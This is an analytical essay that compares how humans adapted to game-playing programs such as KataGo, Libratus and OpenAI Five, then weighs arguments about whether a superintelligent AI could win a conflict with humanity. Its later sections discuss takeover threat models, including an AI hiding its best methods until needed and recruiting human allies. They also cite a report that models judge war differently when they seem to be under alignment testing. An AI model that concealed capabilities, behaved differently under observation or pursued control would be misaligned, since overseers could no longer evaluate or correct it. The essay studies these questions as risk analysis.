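Speed can protect a lead because people can't learn to click as fast as a machine. But a fast program can also win games with mediocre strategy, and nobody notices the weakness until an opponent finds a way to avoid the fights where speed helps it.

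### Eleven cases compared

The table compares programs that faced at least some opponents who knew what they were playing and had a chance to adapt. It leaves out AlphaStar's ladder games because most of those opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar. "Changes" means changes made to the program after opponents could start studying it.

| Program | Equilibrium methods | Search in play | Training opponents | Changes | Copy available | Games per opponent | Speed advantage | Lead after adaptation |
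|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fritz, 2002 | No | Deep | None | Choice of openings | Yes | 8 | None | Level |
| Deep Fritz, 2006 | No | Deep | None | Opening book | Yes | 6 | None | Kept |
| AlphaGo, 2016–17 | No | Deep | Itself | Between matches | No | 3 to 5 per match | None | Kept |
| KataGo, 2022 | No | Deep | Itself | None | Yes | Unlimited | None | Lost |
| KataGo, 2023–24 | No | Deep | Itself, some ring positions | Every few months | Yes | Unlimited | None | Lost |
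| Claudico, 2015 | Yes | Last betting round | Itself | Some tuning | No | 20,000 hands | None | Finished behind |
| Libratus, 2017 | Yes | Later rounds | Itself | Every night | No | 30,000 hands | None | Kept |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Yes, but six players | Mostly after first round | Itself | None | No | Under 4,000 hands on average | None | Kept |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | No | None | Many agents | New agent each game | No | 6 | Large | Lost the return game |
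| OpenAI one-on-one bot, 2017 | No | None | Itself | None at public event | No | Over 1,000 in total | Large | Lost to exploits |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | No | None | Itself and older versions | None | No | At least 10 for one team | Large | Lost to one team |

Seven of the eleven programs did not keep a lead against the opponents who adapted best, so always predicting failure would be right seven times. The rule "programs that search keep their lead" does only slightly better. It is right eight times if Claudico counts as having too little search, and fails for Deep Fritz in 2002 and both versions of KataGo. The rule "programs that use equilibrium methods keep their lead" is also right eight times. It fails for Claudico, which lost despite using them, and for AlphaGo and the 2006 Deep Fritz, which won without them.

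Eight out of eleven is weak evidence, because coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time. With seven unrelated features to choose from, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is about 57%.

The other features are weaker predictors. Pluribus kept its lead without updates, and KataGo's updates did not stop new ring attacks. Training the ring adversary required a copy of the machine, but people beat Claudico, AlphaStar and both Dota 2 bots without one. Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz before both of his matches. He drew in 2002 but lost in 2006, after the engine had become much stronger. Greater strength does not guarantee a lasting lead, however, since KataGo was further above the best humans than Deep Fritz ever was and was still vulnerable to ring attacks.

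All three programs with a large speed advantage lost games to people who had found a weakness. None of them used search, so the table can't show whether the speed advantage or the lack of search mattered.

Tests that change one feature of a single program are better evidence. Raising KataGo's search from nothing to ten million visits cut the ring adversary's win rate from 100% to 72%. Adding exploiters to a small version of AlphaStar's league raised the main agents' rating by almost 300 points. Search and varied training both help. But even at ten million visits, far more search than anybody would use in practice, KataGo still lost most of its games against the ring adversary.

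Most of the beaten programs made a mistake that people could recognise and cause again. Claudico misread certain bet sizes, KataGo missed threats to its ring-shaped groups of stones, and OpenAI Five defended badly against split-pushing. Lee Sedol also found a mistake in AlphaGo, but he could not recreate the position and won only one game. Whether people can repeatedly cause a program's mistake explains the results better than any column in the table, but it is hard to use as a forecast because people usually discover such mistakes by beating the program. An adversarial program trained against it can sometimes find one earlier.

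### Cases outside the table

The shogi program AWAKE lost an official game in April 2015 through a mistake that was already public. In shogi, or Japanese chess, players can drop pieces they have captured back on the board as their own. AWAKE would sometimes drop a bishop deep in enemy territory, where it could not escape. An amateur used this to win a public challenge earlier that year. The professional Chikara Akutsu, who had a copy of the program to practise with, set the same trap in the official game. The rules did not allow AWAKE's developer, Ryoichi Kose, to fix the program beforehand. AWAKE dropped the bishop, and Kose resigned after only 21 moves.

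AWAKE searched deeply, so the search rule fails in this case. Its fixed code and the available copy predict the result correctly, though the fault itself would have been a much better predictor than either. Shogi programs have since become far stronger than the top professionals, as chess engines did after their own period of anti-computer play.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a Stratego program that DeepMind trained to approach an equilibrium without search. Training penalized DeepNash for moving away from a reference strategy, so that its own strategy settled instead of cycling. The strategy it settled on became the next reference, and the process repeated. For simple games, this sequence provably converges to an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues expected DeepNash to be robust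 against opponents who tried to exploit it.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place. Sokota and colleagues discount this result because most of the strong players had left the site, and because DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy and so had no reason to look for a weakness they could use again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash played openly and scored 19–9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. They may have exploited it, or it may never have been as good as they were. DeepMind later told Sokota's team that the code no longer worked, which ruled out a rematch.

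Ataraxos had a harder test and did much better, losing only one of 20 games against the Stratego champion Pim Niemeijer. The organisers paid him $1,000 plus $100 per win and $50 per draw, for a total of $1,300. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

Ataraxos's matches in Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, are a rare comparison of the same program with and without search. Without search, Ataraxos beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked Barrage player, 26–21 with 3 draws. The version with search then beat him 31–14 with 5 draws, although he already knew its style and how it tended to set up its pieces. Counting draws as half a win, its score rose from 55% to 67%. Luck could explain that difference, since each match had 50 games, but there is no sign that Niemeijer's extra experience helped him.

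The Generals.io program fits the rules worst. It played without search, trained only against the current version of itself and did not change during its two months on the ladder, yet the strongest human won only 26% of their games against it. The program had a clear lead, though it was not dominant in the sense of winning nearly every game.

The network that played on the ladder was an average of the networks from roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which may have partly substituted for training against varied opponents. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network retains the ability to handle opponents that the newest network no longer faces. From early in training onwards, it outperformed the newest network by an average of 65 rating points. The game also limits both sides to one move every half second, which reduces the advantage of fast clicking.

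The two best rules in the table are each right about two of these four new cases. The search rule is right about DeepNash and Ataraxos and wrong about AWAKE and the Generals.io program. The equilibrium rule is right about AWAKE and Ataraxos and wrong about the other two.

### Why the cases settle so little

The fifteen cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. The poker programs all came out of Sandholm and Brown's work at Carnegie Mellon and used equilibrium methods, and their opponents never had a copy to practise with. KataGo appears twice with the same underlying weakness. Programs such as Libratus and OpenAI Five also played different games, so a feature can look protective only because it is common in poker.

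Some programs were also attacked much harder than others. Only KataGo faced an adversary trained on about a million games. "Kept" in the table may therefore mean either that a program had no weakness people could use or that nobody looked hard enough for one. Pluribus's entry might change if somebody trained an adversary against it.

Long trials with serious money at stake are rare. No other match in the table gave players both as much practice and as strong a reason to find a weakness as the Libratus match. Niemeijer played 20 games of full Stratego for a much smaller sum, and the Generals.io players played ordinary ladder games.

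Ataraxos would be a good program to attack next. Its code is public, and it cost less than $8,000 to train, so a university group could probably afford to train an adversary against it. If the adversary found a reliable trick, Niemeijer could try to use it without a computer's help, as Pelrine did with the rings.

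## What the record implies for conflict outside games

Some writers argue that superior intelligence would give an AI only a capped edge, or limited advantage, in war, politics or a struggle for control. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a conflict without fixed rules, each side watches what the other does and adapts.
2. A method that works therefore stops working once the opponent understands it.
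3. Chance and starting resources settle much of the outcome, however skilled the two sides are.
4. Every strategist, however capable, has weaknesses that opponents can look for.
5. So a more intelligent side will do somewhat better, but it can't turn its lead into control over everyone else.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives versions of the first three steps. Grace describes a possible future in which much better advertising soon meets much better resistance, and companies go through a few rounds of attack and defence before settling into a new balance. Grace adds that money, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also bring power, and that AI systems may have little of any of them. Grace presents these points as gaps in the case for catastrophe but still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

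The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that humans in a real conflict would use every AI tool they had, whereas humans playing chess against an engine have to play alone. They also think the distant future is too unpredictable for anyone to gain much from very elaborate plans.

In *Strategy* (1987), the strategist Edward Luttwak made a related claim about wars between people. He argued that success tends to provoke a counter, because an enemy works hardest against whatever is hurting it most.

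None of these writers relies much on hidden weaknesses. That step gets most of its support from the ring attack on KataGo.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "We'd Lose". *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the book's online companion, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI "a dicey affair". *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a point-by-point reply to Grace, also says superhuman AI would likely be able to overpower humanity.

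### Whether an edge wears off as opponents learn

Particular methods do stop being effective in games. Anti-computer chess stopped working as engines improved, and the original ring adversary lost nearly all its games against a retrained KataGo. But a side can keep its lead even if each of its methods eventually fails.

One side can keep its lead even if its opponent eventually counters every method, as long as it finds each new method before the opponent counters the previous one. If it finds a new method every n months and the opponent takes c months to counter each one, it has c/n working methods on average. If it finds one a month and each takes three months to counter, it always has three. If it finds one every three months and each takes a month to counter, it has a working method only a third of the time and loses its lead in between.

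Knowing that opponents will adapt isn't enough to predict which side will benefit. Wu's patches to KataGo came months apart, and researchers broke each version they tested by training a new adversary, so attackers had a working method much of the time. Libratus made repairs every night, and its opponents felt they were always a day behind. Outside games, a more intelligent side would probably develop new attacks and counters faster, although it might need slow physical experiments that intelligence can't speed up much.

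Go professionals improved their general play through study after 2016, but most of the gain came within about two years and left them far behind the programs. The new balance Grace describes after a few rounds could be just as lopsided. In chess, the balance has been stable since about 2008, with humans losing to the programs.

Luttwak's claim also depends on speed, since an enemy has to survive long enough to react. In July 1943, British bombers raiding Hamburg dropped strips of foil that jammed German radar. German night fighters changed their tactics within weeks, and within months they had a radar that the foil did not jam. The British advantage was temporary, as Luttwak would predict, but the raids destroyed much of the city before the Germans adapted.

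### How far chance and resources limit skill

Grace points out that a machine can do much better than people only if a task leaves enough room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

Grace makes an exception for contests. If the value of a skill depends on being better than the opponent, improvement is always useful. Grace therefore expects that AI systems could beat humans in a zero-sum contest, though they would gain no more from winning than humans used to. For someone worried about losing control to an AI, how often the AI wins matters more than how much it gains, and this argument limits only the gain.

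*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar argument from physics. People understand the limits on producing energy so well that they would probably have at least considered whatever a superintelligence built. But considering an invention is much less useful than having it. People have considered fusion power for decades, and the first side to get it working would still have a large advantage.

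Barak and Edelman's argument from chaos is stronger. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a simple one for tomorrow but barely more accurate for next month, because small errors grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. They expect the same of decisions in business and politics, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict. An AI would then have little advantage over a human as a chief executive, though it would be far more useful as an engineer.

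Scores from Swedish army entrance examinations have been cited as evidence that leadership does not mainly require fast and accurate reasoning. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. If leadership mainly required such reasoning, companies would presumably choose leaders with higher scores.

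Grace uses similar evidence, noting that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average and that elephants don't rule over gnats. Grace answers the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to show much by pointing out that the best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart. But chess is an awkward example for this argument, because by the Elo formula a player 2,000 points behind scores about one point in 100,000 games. A general intelligence score may be a poor guide to success even though a large lead in the skill a contest requires is decisive. Earnings data can't show whether an AI's advantage in a conflict would be small, like the effect of IQ on income, or decisive, like a 2,000-point lead in chess.

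The argument from chaos also assumes that a clever side needs long plans. Chess and Go programs choose again after every move, and a side in a war could likewise replan every day. Even if its forecasts were useless beyond a week, they would give it a new advantage each week.

Small advantages add up quickly if a conflict consists of many separate engagements. Suppose one side has an independent 55% chance of winning each one. It wins the majority of 11 engagements about 63% of the time, the majority of 101 about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. Libratus's small edge per hand made its overall win nearly certain in the same way.

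Real engagements are not independent, and one disaster can outweigh a hundred small successes. A weaker side should therefore try to settle a conflict with a few large gambles, while a stronger one should prefer many small contests. Chance limits the stronger side's advantage only if that side can't avoid the gambles.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that a general tendency towards diminishing returns does not rule out a takeover, because an AI would need to find only one elaborate plan that works. This is correct, but the AI would also have to know which plan would work, which is difficult when events are unpredictable.

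### Whether hidden weaknesses help the weaker side

A weakness helps an opponent only if the opponent can find it, create the situation that exposes it, and gain enough from it before somebody fixes it. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* illustrates this with fortresses, blocked chess positions that Stockfish still misjudges even though it beats every human. The post argues by analogy that an AI might be worse than humans at some things and still win a fight for control of the future.

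In a reply to the post, one reader explained why the weakness persists. Every proposed change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games against the existing version, and detecting fortresses has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The reader thought it would be fairly easy to fix the problem in a version that was slightly weaker overall. So an engine may keep a known weakness because it rarely affects the result. The ring weakness in KataGo came up just as rarely until somebody learned how to cause it, and then KataGo lost nearly every game.

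Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story that appeared after the book, is about how hard it is to find weaknesses. A small-town chess player gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master, reasoning that every player has strengths and weaknesses. Another character tells him that he would need a rating of about 2,330 to have that chance, far above his own. She later says that other masters might find the visitor's weaknesses, but that this doesn't mean the local player could. Some readers complained that the local player was a caricature. Another replied that people at AI companies use similar reasoning.

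People needed another program to find the ring attack that beats KataGo, but players found ways to beat the Dota 2 bots without a computer's help. Most of the visitors who beat the 2017 bot were surely weaker than the professionals it had beaten. Much weaker players can therefore find weaknesses in a program, at least if it has stopped learning and has never played against anything like their plan.

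Machines can also learn to exploit human weaknesses, as Leela did in odds games. Barak and Edelman doubt that manipulation would work as well outside games. They argue that an intelligence advantage has diminishing returns, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. But people are far easier to persuade with words than dogs are, and a persuader would not have to convince everyone.

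### Why games may understate human chances

Players in a game can make only the moves its rules allow, but people in conflict with an AI could also cut the power to its computers, refuse to trade with it, or pass laws against running it. Grace notes that AI systems may be unable to own property, vote or receive wages, which would make it hard for them to build up power gradually. An AI could also break rules, but it would probably start with fewer ways to enforce rules of its own.

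The programs also learned under conditions that war doesn't offer. Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero could try a move, see what happened and go back to the same position. Nobody can reset a war, and a system trained on a simulated one learns only from what the designers built into it. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games. Developers now use it to train language models for long programming tasks. But code either passes its tests or fails them, usually within hours, while a political strategy may take years to produce a result, and people can argue about what that result shows.

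Human strength also comes from large groups. About 100,000 people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Grace notes that having John von Neumann among them did not make the work quick. An AI somewhat smarter than the best individual might therefore be much weaker than a society. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI could make up for this by running as a thousand copies that share everything they learn. Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters, and that AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over.

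Allies also make it harder to compare Go with conflicts outside games. During the game, Shin couldn't ask China's best player for advice, and KataGo couldn't recruit anyone from Shin's side. In politics, the strongest party often loses because the others combine against it. That would help humans against an AI only if they cooperated, and the AI could offer some of them a better deal for siding with it.

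Hidden information seems to favour humans less than one might expect, since the best programs handle it well in poker and Stratego. In a real conflict, people could hide a weapon's location or a plan they had never written down, but an AI with access to their phones and computers might know more about them than any poker opponent does.

A side that already controls most of the resources can also refuse to fight. It can keep an AI away from important systems and wait for better tools. An AI could wait too, and it might gain more from waiting if people kept giving it more to do.

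The most important difference is probably machine help. Pelrine beat KataGo with a plan that another program had found, and people facing a hostile AI would have programs looking for its mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic about augmenting humans themselves. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology, which could not have competed with the Model T. The comparison is about better brains and brain-computer interfaces, so it isn't an argument against Barak and Edelman, who expect humans to give most of the work to separate AI tools.

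Barak and Edelman's own chess example raises a harder problem for their view. Teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. If a conflict went the same way, its outcome would depend mainly on whose AI was better. People would need tools that they could trust and that were nearly as capable as the hostile system. Conflict includes both slow tasks and fast-moving events. Grace thinks humans with tools might nearly match an independent AI on large, slow tasks such as scientific research, but do worse where events move quickly.

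### Why games may overstate human chances

Most of the programs that people beat were frozen or changed only occasionally. An opponent that learned during the conflict might work out after one defeat what had gone wrong, and it could also make itself less predictable. KataGo did not react to Pelrine building rings in game after game, while a human professional would have become suspicious by the third.

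Human players could also practise, but a side that decisively loses the first battle of a war may not get to fight a second. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version of KataGo. If his chance of winning each game was about one in 20, someone with only one attempt would have had a 95% chance of losing. The adversary that found the ring attack also lost a great many games before it first beat the full program.

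This objection is weaker if people have a copy of the hostile AI. Its developer would probably have one and could test it in private without a time limit. But the copy may behave differently in tests than in a real conflict. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such an effect for decisions about war. KataGo cannot distinguish a test from a match, so researchers could assume that a trick that worked in private tests would also work in matches.

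Losing a game also does a player little harm. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin's win over KataGo earned him 250 million won, including his match fee, and a car. If he had lost, he could have played KataGo again at home that evening. Players with little to lose will try strange plans, which is how people found most of the weaknesses. A government whose cities are at stake has good reason to avoid such experiments.

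An AI could also keep its best methods secret until it needed them, so its opponents would have no chance to study them beforehand. At the end of Yudkowsky's story, mosquito-sized robots kill both characters while they are arguing about whether a superintelligence could win. The story is fiction and assumes the technology it needs, but it illustrates why the ability to adapt may be useless to people who don't know that a conflict has begun.

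### The two-stone match as an analogy

Shin's match against KataGo resembles the situation Grace describes, in which one side has better judgement and the other starts with more resources. The two stones would stand for what people control before a conflict begins, such as factories, power stations, armies, legal authority and physical access to the computers that run the AI. Shin's refusal to fight would correspond to protecting those resources rather than risking them.

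The analogy supports the modest conclusion that a large enough head start can offset superior skill, even if the weaker side never becomes the better player. This counts against the view that intelligence must beat every other advantage.

Shin's games against KataGo don't show how large a head start humanity would need against a superhuman AI outside Go. His opening lead of 18½ points on a 361-point board is like holding about 53% of the territory to KataGo's 47%, but this doesn't imply that humanity would be safe as long as it held 53% of the world's resources.

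One reason is that a game of Go ends. If Shin had played another 50 moves in his second game and kept losing points at the same rate, he would have lost. In an open-ended conflict, a side that keeps losing ground will eventually be defeated unless it can rebuild or end the conflict.

Resources outside games can also grow. Suppose a lead grows by 1% each turn, as invested money might, while the stronger player takes back 0.1 points. The break-even lead is the loss per turn divided by the growth rate, 0.1/0.01, or 10 points. A lead of 18½ points gains 0.185 and loses 0.1, so it keeps growing, while a lead of 8 points gains only 0.08 and eventually disappears. Nobody knows either number for a conflict with AI, and both would change as the sides developed new technology.

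People's head start can also pass to the AI. A Go stone never changes sides, but a soldier can defect, and a company can hand its operations over to an AI that runs them more cheaply. People could give away much of their lead without any conflict.

The amount of skill needed to offset a material disadvantage varies even within a single game. In Leela's matches, the value of an extra knight depended heavily on the time control and on how Leela had been trained, so we can't infer the value of an army from a two-stone handicap in Go.

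### War games with language models

Better evidence would come from real or simulated conflicts in which both sides adapt and one has more capable AI. Recent war games with language models come closest, but they mostly examine how the models behave.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes simulated conflicts, set in regions where future wars are plausible, in which ordinary commercial models make the decisions. It scores those decisions for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. These scores matter to anyone considering giving a model military authority, but they don't measure whether the model would win a war.

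*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put leading models through simulated nuclear crises and found sophisticated reasoning. It also describes a 2024 comparison between language models and national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their choices. They also could not properly account for differences between opponents, which is a serious handicap against an enemy who adapts, though newer models may do better.

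*AI Arms and Influence* points out that such studies typically ask for a single decision or use simplified rewards. A single decision gives neither side anything to learn from, so it can't show whether an advantage wears off.

Repeated games are more informative. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, models from the same company behaved consistently. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against hostile ones, while Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which proved catastrophic against hostile players. An opponent needs consistent habits like these to develop a counter-strategy. But the tournaments compared models with one another under very simple rules, and *AI Arms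 and Influence* notes that they used an earlier generation of models.

If models judge war differently when they seem to be under test, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* reports, even a realistic war game may not show what a model would do in a real crisis. Actual wars avoid that problem, but the side with better AI may also have more money, better weapons or stronger allies, and a victory doesn't show which of these advantages mattered.

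A more useful war game would borrow its design from the matches in this record. Human experts would play the same AI-led side many times and study the game records between rounds, and the organisers would compare the experts' early and later results. The organisers could run the whole series once with a frozen AI and once with an AI that also learned between rounds. They could then vary the humans' starting resources until the two sides won equally often, as Leela's operators did with knights and rooks. The results would apply only to that war game, but it would measure adaptation and resources together, which neither Go nor the existing simulations do.
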